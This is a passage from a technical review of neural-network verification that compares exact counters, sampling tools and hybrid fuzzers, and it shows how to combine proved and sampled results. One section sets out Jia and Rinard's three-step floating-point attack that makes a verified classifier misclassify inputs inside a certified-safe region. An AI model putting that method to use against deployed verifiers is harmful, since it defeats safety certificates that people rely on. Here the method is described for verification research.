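The main experiment used 16 networks with 15 to 70 hidden units, and ten regions for each network. Eleven of the 22 voice measurements could vary by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The published regions each held about three to four billion inputs. Their sizes factor into sevens and eights, so each of the eleven measurements took seven or eight values. VerQ2 had a time limit of 30 minutes per query.

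| VerQ2's result | Queries | VerQ2, average | Testing every input, average | PROVERO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, R = 1 | 114 | 55.5 s | 80,821 s | 1,800 s |
| Exact, R < 1 | 5 | 73.5 s | 90,262 s | 1,800 s |
| Upper bound on R only | 41 | 1,088 s | 91,523 s | 1,715 s |

In the cases where VerQ2 finished, it was more than a thousand times faster than testing every input. Downing and colleagues estimated the testing times by multiplying the average time per input by the number of inputs in the region. For regions of three to four billion inputs, their figures imply about 40,000 inputs per second, which is slow for networks this small. Webb and colleagues reached more than 50 million samples per second on a very small network. At that speed, testing every input in one of these regions would take about a minute, roughly as long as VerQ2 took. The thousandfold advantage depends heavily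 on how the exhaustive test was programmed.

Exhaustive testing becomes impractical as more features vary. With seven values for each of the 22 measurements, a region would contain 3.9 × 10¹⁸ inputs, and even the faster program would need over 2,000 years. Downing and colleagues varied at most 11 features, so it is not known whether VerQ2 could handle a region this large.

They also gave random sampling the same amount of time VerQ2 had used on each query, and drew no input twice. VerQ2 did better overall, even when they left out the fully robust regions. Downing had described an earlier run of this comparison with a ten-minute limit, in which the symbolic tool either gave an exact result or found more failures than sampling in over half the cases.

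That scoring undervalues sampling, which mainly produces an estimate of R. If one input in ten fails, 26,500 random runs estimate R, which is then 0.9, to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. At the baseline's speed, this takes under a second. VerQ2 would list some of the hundreds of millions of failures and report an upper bound on R close to 1.

Downing and colleagues compared VerQ2 with PROVERO, the sampling tool that tests p against a threshold. They wrote their own version of PROVERO and searched for the best threshold by repeated halving. On the 119 queries that VerQ2 solved exactly, PROVERO confined R to a range 0.00195 wide on average, with an error probability of 0.01. VerQ2's answers were better because they were exact and sound.

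The 1,800-second running time is less informative, because every run on these queries reached the time limit. PROVERO could stop early only if its range shrank to 0.001, which was also the margin of its test. The width of 0.00195 is 1/512, the result of halving the interval from 0 to 1 nine times. With a margin of 0.001, a test for a failure rate near 0.001 needs roughly 100,000 samples, which take a few seconds at the baseline's speed. PROVERO may therefore have reached its answer long before the limit.

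On the 41 unfinished queries, VerQ2's upper bound on R was on average 0.056 higher than PROVERO's. That gap is almost 30 times the width of PROVERO's ranges on the other queries, though Downing and colleagues call the two tools comparable here. With a gap this large, a buyer using VerQ2 could read that R is at most 0.99 when sampling would have put it below 0.94.

All these results come from VerQ2's own developers. The networks are also tiny, with at most 70 hidden units, while the photograph classifiers that PROVERO handled have millions.

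### A region with few failures that VerQ2 did not finish

One of the unfinished regions contained 3,855,122,432 inputs. VerQ2 listed 10,179 failures before it stopped, so R is at most 0.9999974. The exact count did not finish even though the region could be almost perfectly robust.

The listing time depends on the number of failures, which is p multiplied by the size of the region. If that run used its full half hour, it listed about six failures per second. If all 22 measurements varied and the failure rate were the same as in the region with 374 failures (about 1.27 × 10⁻⁷), there would be about 5 × 10¹¹ failures, and listing them at six per second would take almost 3,000 years. So with this engine, Downing and Bultan's proposal to use symbolic analysis where R is high helps only if the region is also small enough to contain few failures.

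The same speed gives a rough idea of when listing finds failures faster than sampling. A sampler that tests 40,000 inputs per second finds 40,000p failures per second, so listing is faster when p is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the sampler tests 50 million inputs per second, listing is faster only when p is below about 10⁻⁷.

### How much the counting added

The count was zero in 114 of the 119 exact cases. A yes/no verifier would have given the same answer, and such verifiers already exist for quantized networks. Counting made a difference to the exact results in only five of the 160 queries.

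In a hybrid that sends each whole query to one tool or the other, a fast yes/no verifier backed by sampling would have covered most of what VerQ2 achieved. Proofs matter even more in a hybrid that divides regions, because its exact engine has to prove that some parts are wholly safe or wholly unsafe and then measure their size. If a part is a box, its size is the product of its side lengths, so no model counting is needed.

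The five cases are still valuable because sampling is weakest in regions with a few hundred failures. A hybrid could therefore use an exact counter only on small parts where a proof of safety has failed and a first sample has found no failures.

### Why no counter is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has any failure in a region is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting the failures is at least as hard. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting them is #P-complete, so a method that was fast on all networks could also quickly count the solutions of any logical formula. They built on the known NP-completeness proof, which turns a formula into a network, and showed that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input.

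*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) had proved a similar result for binarized networks, whose hidden layers use only the weights +1 and −1. Approximating the count is still hard if the permitted error is relative to the true count. If the true count is zero, an estimate within, say, 10% of it must also be zero, so a method that guaranteed this accuracy would also decide whether any failure exists. No fast randomized method can do this for every network unless NP equals RP, a class of problems that randomized algorithms solve quickly. Most researchers think the two classes are not equal.

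These worst-case results do not rule out quick answers for particular networks, but Marzari and colleagues' own exact counter was slow in practice. It repeatedly halves a region and calls a yes/no verifier until each part is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. With two input features and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took 196 to 234 minutes. With five or ten features, it did not finish in 24 hours.

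Their approximate method, CountingProVe, counts only a randomly chosen part of the region:

1. Sample some failures and split the region so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side at random, and repeat until the remaining part is small enough to count exactly.
3. After s splits, multiply the number of failures in that part by 2^s.

Each failure survives the splits with probability 2^(−s), so the result is correct on average even if the splits are uneven. For a lower bound, CountingProVe divides the result by 2^β and takes the smallest value from t repetitions. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. It implies that the value from one repetition is too high with probability at most 2^(−β), and that all t values are too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the lower bound is too high with probability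 at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the failures.

Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a standard set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. For one network, CountingProVe placed the failure rate between 1.23% and 4.21% in about four hours, while the exact counter failed to finish in 24 hours. Plain sampling with 26,500 random runs gives a narrower interval than CountingProVe's, with 99% confidence, and takes seconds at most.

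### Other counters

NPAQ, the tool that Baluta, Shen and colleagues built for binarized networks, has a running time that does not noticeably depend on the number of failures. Each hidden unit in such a network only checks whether enough of its inputs are on, for instance whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. NPAQ translates these checks into a logical formula. The translation adds helper variables, and one input can sometimes match several settings of them, so the counter has to count distinct inputs instead of all solutions. It then divides the solutions at random into many small groups, lists one group with a solver, and scales up. The result r satisfies

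C/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)C

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is the true count. Here ε is a relative error, which makes the guarantee meaningful for rare failures too.

NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, on networks with up to 51,410 parameters. The default settings were loose (ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2), so an estimate could be off by a factor of up to 1.8, and by more than that up to one time in five. Tightening ε to 0.1 raised the time for one query from 0.34 to 8.79 hours but changed the estimate by only about 3%.

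The robustness queries were a poor test of NPAQ because they were small enough to answer by testing every input. They used black-and-white images of 100 pixels with at most five pixels flipped, so the largest region held about 75 million inputs. Even at 40,000 inputs per second, testing them all takes about half an hour and gives an exact answer, whereas NPAQ failed to finish 26 of these queries in 24 hours. NPAQ is more useful for the paper's other queries, on fairness and hidden triggers, which covered 2⁶⁶ or 2⁹⁶ inputs. Marzari and colleagues add that turning an ordinary network into a binarized one generally does not preserve its failures, so NPAQ cannot count failures for ordinary networks this way.

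A more general method treats the network as software. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) translates a trained model into a C program, uses an existing program checker to turn the program into a logical formula, and passes the formula to standard model counters. This worked for a small four-layer network trained to imitate ACAS Xu. For one safety property, all 228 relevant test inputs were safe, but the counters found that only 73.56% of the inputs covered by the property were safe. Random sampling from those inputs would have exposed a gap this large within a few runs. The counters could not handle any neural network trained on handwritten digits, even after Usman and colleagues halved the formula's size by fixing 10% of the pixels.

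Exact tools did produce counts for a decision tree that classifies images of digits, but one of the results is a reason to be cautious about such tools. For an image of a 4, the exact count gave a robustness of 99.99%, while sampling 10,000 random perturbations gave an estimate of 63.58%. The standard error of that estimate is about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the difference. Either one of the figures is wrong or they describe different sets of inputs.

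StarV, a verifier presented in 2025, measures probability instead of counting. It represents a set of inputs as a "ProbStar", which Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines by a centre c, a matrix V and linear constraints on a random vector α:

X = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d and α normally distributed

A layer's weights and biases change only c and V. If a ReLU unit can be either on or off, StarV splits the set in two and adds a constraint to each half. At the output, it finds the portion of each set that violates the safety property and computes the probability that α falls there, so inputs near the centre of the distribution count for more than those near the edge. StarV can save time by discarding sets with very small probabilities, in which case it returns lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

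Tran, Choi and colleagues ran 90 queries on unsafe ACAS Xu networks in *StarV*, taking about 24 hours on 16 processor cores. In one of the hardest published cases, StarV split the inputs into 376,352 sets and reported a violation probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,287 seconds. A yes/no verifier found a violation in 1.6 seconds. Discarding the small sets cut StarV's time to 228 seconds but gave a range for the probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.054, too wide to be useful for a rare failure.

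In the same case, 10 million random samples gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or four violations. StarV's figure would mean about 91, so the two results are incompatible if both used the same distribution. StarV's sets may be exact, but its final step is numerical, because the probability that a normal vector meets several linear constraints generally has no simple formula. As with the decision tree, checking an exact tool against a random sample takes little compute whenever the tool's answer implies at least a few dozen failures in the sample. A hybrid verifier could run this check routinely.

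### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers reason about ideal real numbers, but computers run most networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. A proof about the ideal network can therefore be false for the program that actually runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this mismatch into an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that in principle either proves robustness or finds a failure. They used image classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and proceeded in three steps:

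1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the region around it is free of failures.
2. Find the input in that region where the correct class has the smallest lead, which is now close to zero.
3. Change this input by tiny random amounts, around 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, until rounding error changes the class.

The result is a misclassified image inside a region that MIPVerify had certified as safe. The attack has to target a particular implementation, because different programs for the same network add numbers in different orders and so round differently. Jia and Rinard also proved that suitable starting images exist for essentially any continuous network that is robust somewhere. When they could also choose the network's design or weights, they made CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, return wrong results.

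These failures barely affect R, since they occur only where two classes are almost tied. But they do matter for a claim that R is exactly 1, especially against an attacker, and this is the claim that the symbolic half of a hybrid has to prove. One remedy is to account for the largest possible rounding error in the proof, as some bound-propagation tools do. This makes the proof valid but harder to obtain.

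Jia and Rinard also mention quantized networks as a remedy. VerQ2's whole-number formulas include every rounding step, so its counts have no such gap. However, the guarantee applies to the quantized network, and not necessarily to the full-precision network it came from. The device must also round exactly as the formulas do. VerQ2 rounds each unit's sum once, at the end, so a chip that rounds after every multiplication would be running a different network.

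## What combined random and symbolic testing achieved on ordinary software

Downing and Bultan cited three tools that test ordinary programs, Driller, DigFuzz and JDoop, to support their proposal. Each combines symbolic execution with a random method that needs little computation, and each did better than the random method alone. The gains were mostly small and came from inputs that random testing was very unlikely to generate. None of the tools estimates a failure rate or proves that a program is free of failures, so they are weaker evidence for a hybrid verifier than the proposal suggests.

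### Why each method stalls

Consider a program that reads a 40-character text and a whole number x between 0 and 2³² − 1:

```
vowels = 0
for ch in text:
    if ch in "aeiou":
        vowels = vowels + 1

if x * x == 152399025:
    print(vowels)
```

The condition on x comes from *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016), and only x = 12345 satisfies it. A random guess succeeds once in 4.3 billion tries. At 417 runs per second, the average speed of plain random testing in the DigFuzz experiments, that many tries would take about four months. Random inputs cover the loop almost immediately and then make no further progress.

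Symbolic execution has the opposite problem. A constraint solver finds x = 12345 at once, but the path forks at every character of the text, so there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) paths through the loop. The loop has no effect on x, yet an engine that tries to explore every path cannot finish in a practical amount of time, a problem known as path explosion.

A hybrid avoids both problems by starting from an ordinary run, say with x = 5. It retraces that run's path with formulas, then uses the solver to find an input that takes the same path up to the last condition and satisfies it. This mixture of concrete and symbolic execution is called concolic execution. The random method then continues from the new input. In most such tools it is a fuzzer, which makes small random changes to earlier inputs and keeps any new inputs that reach new code.

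### Driller

Driller starts with a fuzzer called AFL and uses symbolic execution only when AFL stops finding new paths. Stephens and colleagues tested it on 126 programs from a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran for automated security tools. Each program contained deliberate memory errors, and a tool succeeded if it made the program crash within 24 hours.

| Method | Programs crashed |
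|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Either of these, run separately | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

Driller crashed nine programs that AFL could not. Symbolic execution alone had crashed three of those, so six successes required the combination.

The fuzzer AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and symbolic execution found new inputs for 13 of them, only 101 inputs in all. In those 13 programs, AFL's first round accounted for 28% of the code transitions seen during the experiment, symbolic execution added 15%, and the fuzzing that followed added 57%. Most of the benefit came from letting fuzzing, which takes less computation, continue past a check that had blocked it.

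Driller had more computing power available in this comparison. Each program had four processor cores for AFL, and Driller could also use a shared pool of 64 for symbolic execution. The results also appear to come from one run per method, although AFL is random and its results vary between runs. Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, called the approach viable in the mailing-list thread *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (Eißfeldt, 2016) and said other experiments supported it. But he would not have chosen DARPA's artificial programs or AFL's slow emulated mode for the test.

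### DigFuzz

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Send Hardest Problems My Way*, reran Driller on 118 of the same programs and found that a stalled fuzzer is a poor signal for when to start symbolic execution. More than 85% of the stalls lasted under 100 seconds, while one symbolic run took 1,654 seconds on average, so AFL was usually finding new paths again before the run finished. In 12 hours, Driller processed only 7% of the inputs that AFL had kept. On more than half the programs it never used symbolic execution, although their source code also contained narrow checks. A fuzzer blocked at one check can still find new paths elsewhere, so it never counts as stalled.

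DigFuzz runs both methods from the start and uses the fuzzer's own runs to decide which path to solve next. At each condition, it counts how often the program took each of the two branches. If the counts are a and b, the estimated probability of the first branch is

P = a / (a + b) if a > 0

P = 3 / b if a = 0

The second line is the 95% upper bound for a sample without failures, where b is the number of tries. DigFuzz multiplies these estimates along each path and sends the least likely unexplored path to the symbolic engine. For example, if none of 3,000 runs took a branch, its estimated probability is 0.001. If two earlier conditions on the path have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the path's estimated probability is 0.00015.

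The numbers are statistically rough because AFL mutates earlier inputs instead of drawing them independently, and because DigFuzz uses 3/b, an upper limit, as an estimate. Zhao and colleagues concede the bias but argue that it helps, because it gives even lower scores to the branches that AFL rarely reaches. That is a fair reason to use the numbers for ranking, but not as failure rates.

The DigFuzz paper compared DigFuzz with Driller, with plain AFL, and with a version that also ran symbolic execution from the start but chose its inputs at random. Each tool had three 12-hour runs. The averages below are calculated from the paper's counts of programs crashed in one, two or all three runs.

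| Tool | Crashed in every run | Crashed in at least one run | Average per run | Average traced to symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigFuzz | 73 | 81 | 77.0 | 10.7 |
| Random choice of inputs | 68 | 77 | 72.7 | 6.0 |
| Driller | 67 | 75 | 71.0 | 4.3 |
| AFL alone | 68 | 73 | 70.3 | none |

In this experiment, Driller crashed an average of less than one more program per run than AFL alone. Its original gain was nine, but here it had half the time and fewer cores, and the people running the experiment had built a competitor. Starting symbolic execution earlier added 1.7 programs per run, and choosing the paths well added another 4.3. The choice had to require little computation, because a system that calculated the expected computation for both methods before each path crashed only about 30 programs.

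The last column overstates what symbolic execution contributed. Zhao and colleagues traced 10.7 of DigFuzz's crashes per run to an input from the symbolic engine, but DigFuzz crashed only 6.7 more programs than AFL. AFL alone would apparently have crashed about four of the 10.7. By the same calculation, symbolic execution added only 0.7 of Driller's 4.3 traced crashes. The paper's main comparison, 12 crashes for DigFuzz against 5 for Driller, counts the traced crashes in each tool's best of three runs.

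DigFuzz had three processes per program, while plain AFL had two. Zhao and colleagues did not test symbolic execution alone or give AFL a third process, so the table doesn't show how much the combination improves on either method alone with the same computing resources.

A second test used four small real programs with artificial bugs, each triggered by a particular four-byte value. Plain AFL found two bugs and DigFuzz found 114. The researchers then gave every tool a dictionary of constants extracted from the programs. In three of the four programs, AFL now found 134 bugs and DigFuzz found 135, so the solver added little once AFL had the dictionary. In the fourth program, DigFuzz still found more bugs than AFL, 167 to 125.

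DigFuzz failed on large programs for a different reason. On more than 20 of them, its symbolic engine, angr, covered on average less than 10% of the branches in a run before it reached an operating-system call it could not handle. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, notes that angr's limits also apply to Driller, which uses the same engine.

### JDoop

JDoop tests Java code, where a test has to build objects by calling methods in a suitable order. In *Study of integrating random and symbolic testing for object-oriented software*, Dimjašević, Howar and colleagues (2018) used Randoop to build these call sequences. Randoop is a random tester that extends sequences that have run without errors. JDart, a symbolic engine, then takes some of the sequences and solves for numbers that would make the program take other branches. Randoop uses those numbers in its next round.

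This comparison was fairer than the other two because JDoop and Randoop each had one hour and four cores for each of 41 open-source projects, with five repetitions. Adding symbolic execution made no difference to coverage in about half the projects and slightly reduced it in two. In the rest, JDoop covered 9.6% more branches than Randoop on average, and 44% more in the best case. Randoop's coverage barely varied between repetitions, which suggests that it had reached its limit and that the extra branches came from JDart. The study did not test JDart alone, and it measured coverage, not bugs.

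The best settings gave Randoop nine minutes of every ten. Dimjašević and colleagues concluded that a more reliable symbolic engine would not bring large gains. JDart failed in at most 2.5% of its runs, but many successful runs found only one path because nothing in the test depended on the numbers. Even when JDart also executed calls to native code, which it normally skips, two thirds of its runs found only one path.

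### Whether hybrids still beat plain fuzzers

Fuzzers have improved since 2019, partly by adopting ways to pass narrow checks with little computation. AFL++, a successor to AFL, can identify which input bytes reach a comparison and replace them with the value needed to match. *Fuzzing Symbolic Expressions* (2021) compared several tools, each running alongside the same two fuzzing processes. AFL++ often reached about the same coverage as Eclipser, which uses an approximate form of concolic execution.

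The same study introduced Fuzzolic, a hybrid that looks for solutions by mutating inputs instead of solving every formula exactly. On the network tool tcpdump it took 1.8 seconds per input, while the older hybrid QSYM took 71.4. So the better hybrids have also moved towards fast, approximate solving. Fuzzolic still had to run alongside an ordinary fuzzer to get good results.

*Fuzzing-based Mutation Testing of C/C++ Software in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compared AFL++ with and without the symbolic engine SymCC, giving each version 10,000 seconds and ten runs. The task was to find inputs that distinguish a program from copies with small deliberate errors. On a library called ASN1lib, which had 1,347 such copies, the best runs gave these results:

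| Method | Faulty copies detected |
|---|---|
| SEMuP, a separate symbolic tool | 1,018 |
| AFL++ alone | 1,200 |
| AFL++ with SymCC | 1,222 |
| AFL++ and SEMuP, run separately | 1,275 |

The hybrid detected 34 copies that plain AFL++ missed and missed 12 that AFL++ detected. Running two unconnected tools would have found 53 more than the hybrid, although it would have used the computing resources of both. Driller had beaten the combined results of its two methods run separately, but this hybrid did not. SEMuP and SymCC are different engines, so part of the gap may come from the engine rather than from how the methods were combined.

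Developers still use hybrids for checks that other methods can't get past. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system that uses AI to find and analyze software flaws, includes one for tight branch conditions. Its developers found that existing hybrids handled external library functions poorly, so they used a language model to write substitutes. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), another survey, concludes that constraint solving measurably improves fuzzing. The results above support this, but the improvement over a good modern fuzzer can be as small as 2%.

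### When random testing is the better choice

Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, calculated how slow an ideal systematic tester can be before random testing overtakes it. Their model sorts a program's inputs into k groups, where the inputs in a group either all work or all expose the same error. The systematic tester tries exactly one input from each group, while the random tester draws from all inputs and often repeats a group. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units.

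The goal is to reach a confidence x, meaning that a share x of all inputs lies in groups already tried. If the groups are equal in size, the expected shares after n units of time are

random: 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/k)

systematic: n / (ck)

Random testing starts faster, but more and more of its draws are wasted as it goes on. Setting both shares equal to x and eliminating n gives the break-even cost:

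c = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / x

If a systematic test takes more than about 4.65 times as long as a random one, random testing reaches 99% confidence first, even though systematic testing wastes no tests.

For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derived an upper limit on the break-even cost:

c ≤ 1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

The limit is about 4 for 90% confidence and 37 for 99%, and it rises about tenfold with each additional nine in the confidence level. A systematic tester slower than this does worse than random testing on average, whatever the program. The worst case for random testing is a program in which a share e(1 − x) of the inputs, or 2.7% for x = 0.99, is divided into very many tiny groups and all the other inputs form one group. Most programs should be easier for random testing. In the simulations in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015),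 the break-even point at 99% confidence never exceeded 7.

Real symbolic engines are much slower than these limits allow. In the DigFuzz experiments, an ordinary run took 0.0024 seconds and a symbolic run took 1,654 seconds. Each symbolic run in DigFuzz's case study generated roughly 14 inputs, and even counting all of them, c is about 50,000. By the formula, random testing is ahead up to a confidence of about 99.999%. This explains why AFL alone accounts for most of the crashes in every experiment.

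The result changes if the goal is to find as many errors as possible and most groups are tiny. In one simulation, most of the 1,000 groups each held less than a millionth of the inputs, and the errors were mainly in small groups. Random testing found fewer than three of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and a systematic tester could have been 100 times slower and still matched it. Böhme and Paul also proved that a tester that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing at the right moment is on average no slower than either method alone, but choosing that moment requires a cost model.

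### Finding inputs and proving their absence

The software hybrids Driller, DigFuzz and JDoop use symbolic execution to find inputs, whereas a hybrid network verifier would use symbolic analysis mainly to prove that parts of a region contain no failures. The success of these tools is therefore little evidence that symbolic analysis can tell a fully robust region from a nearly robust one, which is what Downing and Bultan most wanted from it.

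Fuzzers also produce the wrong kind of sample for measuring R. They keep and mutate whichever inputs reach new code, so the share of crashes among their inputs is not an estimate of p. The Driller and DigFuzz experiments stopped at the first crash. A failing input that occurs once in 2³² draws can be very important to someone looking for bugs, but it adds only 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the failure rate. That is irrelevant to an estimate with a tolerance of 0.01, though the input does refute a claim that p is zero.

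Böhme and Paul's model also overstates what sampling achieves when the goal is a guarantee. It counts a random test as covering the input's whole group, but sampling doesn't reveal where the groups begin and end. A proof does settle every input it covers. VerQ2 proved regions of about three billion inputs fully robust in 55.5 seconds on average. In that time, a sampler running 40,000 inputs per second could test 2.2 million. If none failed, the bound would be p ≤ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which still allows about 4,000 failures in such a region. A successful proof can therefore establish far more than sampling can in the same time. The software experiments could not show this advantage because their tools did not attempt proofs.

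### Narrow checks and continuous networks

A program can behave normally for every value except 12345. A ReLU network on real-valued inputs can't do this, because its outputs change continuously. With the score s(x) from multilevel splitting, an input fails when s(x) ≥ 0. If s(x) = m > 0 at some input, and s changes by at most L per unit of distance, every input in the region within distance m/L also fails.

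This helps less than one might expect. A neighbourhood that spans half the permitted range of each of 784 pixels fills 0.5⁷⁸⁴ of the region, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Continuity also sets no limit on how steep a network can be. Where inputs are multiples of 1/16, three hidden units are enough to build an exact check for the value a:

t(x) = 16·[ReLU(x − a + 1/16) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − 1/16)]

This equals 1 at x = a and 0 at every other permitted value. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such closely matched weights, but someone could set them deliberately.

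The more useful difference is that a network's score usually shows when an input is getting closer to a failure. The condition x * x == 152399025 is only true or false, so a plain fuzzer can't tell whether it is getting closer. Multilevel splitting and gradient attacks follow the network's score towards failures without a solver. They can therefore do much of what symbolic execution does for Driller with less computation, just as a dictionary of constants could for programs. Symbolic reasoning is still needed to find isolated failures that the score doesn't lead to, and to prove that there are none.

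Rare paths are also harder to identify in networks than in programs. Many inputs to a program follow the same path, so DigFuzz can recognize a rare one. In a ReLU network, each activation pattern is a path, and 300 hidden units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. Far fewer occur in a given region, but StarV still needed 376,352 sets for one query on a network of that size. In a large network, two random inputs may almost never share a pattern. If so, every path looks rare, and sending the rarest to a solver is no better than choosing at random. Rarity is also the wrong target, because a rare pattern need not contain a failure.

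DigFuzz's counts can still help with single units. If a unit was on in all of 3,000 independent samples, then with 95% confidence it is off in at most about 0.1% of the region. A symbolic tool could then try to prove that the unit is always on, and a successful proof would remove a fork from the analysis.

DigFuzz's criticism of Driller applies to network verifiers too. A hybrid verifier should run proofs that need little compute early instead of waiting for sampling to stall, because a sampler estimating R never visibly gets stuck. It should choose carefully where to attempt proofs that need more compute, since DigFuzz gained more from better choices than from starting earlier. The sample used to estimate R must also exclude inputs found by any search for failures, or the estimate will be biased.

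The experiments also suggest comparing a hybrid verifier with symbolic reasoning alone, with sampling alone, and with the two run separately, all at equal total computing time. The separate runs matter because a hybrid lost to them on ASN1lib. The sampling method should be strong, such as multilevel splitting, because a weak baseline made symbolic execution look better on the programs with artificial bugs. Informed sampling of program paths is a closer precedent for the verifier itself. It analyzes some paths exactly and uses sampling to estimate the probability of failure on the rest.

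## Merging proved parts and sampled parts into one estimate

Once a verifier has proved results for some parts of a region and sampled the rest, it can combine the results in a weighted average. This reduces the sampling error by an easily calculated amount. Because the average mixes proved results with statistical estimates, a report has to distinguish between the two.

### The combined estimate

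Suppose symbolic analysis has settled a share f of the perturbation region. For each settled part it has either proved that the part is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, or counted the failures exactly. Let μ_exact be the share of correct inputs within the settled parts and μ_rest the share within the undecided parts. Then

R = f·μ_exact + (1 − f)·μ_rest

Only μ_rest is unknown. Draw n inputs uniformly from the undecided parts and let μ̂_sampled be the share that the network gets right. The combined estimate is

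μ̂ = f·μ_exact + (1 − f)·μ̂_sampled

and its error is

μ̂ − R = (1 − f)·(μ̂_sampled − μ_rest)

Any error in the sampled part therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − f. A tolerance of ε for R allows a tolerance of ε/(1 − f) for the undecided parts, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n ≥ (1 − f)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.01, plain sampling needs about 26,500 samples. If a proof has settled 90% of the region, 265 are enough.

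The saving is smaller when failures are rare. If the settled parts are all safe, every failure lies in the undecided parts, where the failure rate rises to p/(1 − f). The standard error becomes

SE = √(p(1 − f − p) / n)

which, for small p, is smaller than before only by the factor √(1 − f). A relative error of 10% now takes about 100(1 − f)/p samples, so settling 90% of the region saves a factor of ten, not a hundred. In the region with 374 failures, a 99% chance of finding at least one takes 36 million plain samples. It takes 3.6 million if a proof covers 90% of the region and about 36,000 if it covers 99.9%. This holds for isolated pockets of failures too, because the draws are still uniform and independent.

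In *Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions*, Liu, Regier and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result for averages used to train machine-learning models. They sum the most probable cases exactly and sample the others. For the same number of samples, the variance is at most 1 − f times that of sampling alone. In one experiment with eight cases, one case held about 95% of the probability, and summing it exactly removed nearly all the variance. When the eight cases were equally likely, the gain was small.

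They also compared the methods using the same amount of computation, counting each exact case as one sample. In network verification, a proof takes far more computation than one run of the network. But by the same bound, a proof that uses a fraction b of the computing time is guaranteed to be worthwhile if it settles more than a fraction b of the region.

The combined estimate is a special case of stratified sampling, which samples each part separately and weights the results by size. If part i makes up a share w_i of the region and gets n_i samples, then

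μ̂ = Σ w_i μ̂_i, with variance Σ w_i² μ_i(1 − μ_i) / n_i

In a proved part μ_i is 0 or 1, so the part adds no variance and needs no samples. The sum is this simple because R is an average. Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, built a similar hybrid to measure how much secret information a program leaks. Leakage is not an average over a program's components, so they had to derive a bias correction and a confidence interval for it.

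### Keeping the sound interval apart from the estimate

Let s be the share of the region that the verifier has proved safe and u the share that it has proved unsafe, with exactly counted parts divided between the two. Then it is certain that

s ≤ R ≤ 1 − u

The width of this sound interval is 1 − f, and no amount of sampling can narrow it. Suppose a verifier proves 90% of a region safe and 2% unsafe, then draws 1,000 inputs from the remaining 8% and finds that the network gets 950 right. A report could give the results like this:

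| Claim | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sound interval for R | 0.900 to 0.980 | Proof |
| Estimate of R | 0.976 | 1,000 samples from the undecided 8% |
| Statistical interval for R | 0.972 to 0.980 | Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01, cut off at the sound upper limit |

The upper end of the last interval is certain, but the lower end has up to a 0.01 probability of being wrong. The proof alone doesn't rule out every value of R below 0.95.

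The distinction between the estimate and the sound interval matters most when sampling finds no failures. If the verifier has proved 99.9% of a region safe and no sampled point in the rest fails, the estimate is exactly 1, but the sound interval still runs from 0.999 to 1. Writing "R = 1" would wrongly present a statistical result as a proof.

Verifiers that analyze models of random systems, such as network protocols, have a similar problem. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues) reports on a 2020 competition that sorted results by strength of guarantee. The strictest track required the exact value. Others allowed floating-point rounding, a small guaranteed error, or an error of up to 5% with 95% probability, and the loosest admitted methods that are usually accurate but guarantee nothing. All nine tools entered the loosest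 track and only one entered the strictest. The previous year's competition had used a single standard, which put tools with slower, guaranteed algorithms at a disadvantage. Ranking hybrid verifiers by speed, without considering how much of each answer is proved, could similarly disadvantage those that prove more.

The labels on the parts also need checking. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes VeRAPAk, which sorts a region's area into safe, unsafe and unknown until nothing unknown remains or time runs out. VeRAPAk labels a box unsafe as soon as it contains one failure. The safe area can serve as s, but the unsafe boxes still count as undecided and their area cannot serve as u, because most inputs in them may be classified correctly.

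RF-ProVe, a method from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), uses randomized decision trees to propose boxes, then draws more samples to check that each box is pure. Because this gives high confidence in the boxes but no proof, they count as statistical results, and their error probability has to be added to that of the final estimate.

### Informed sampling of program paths

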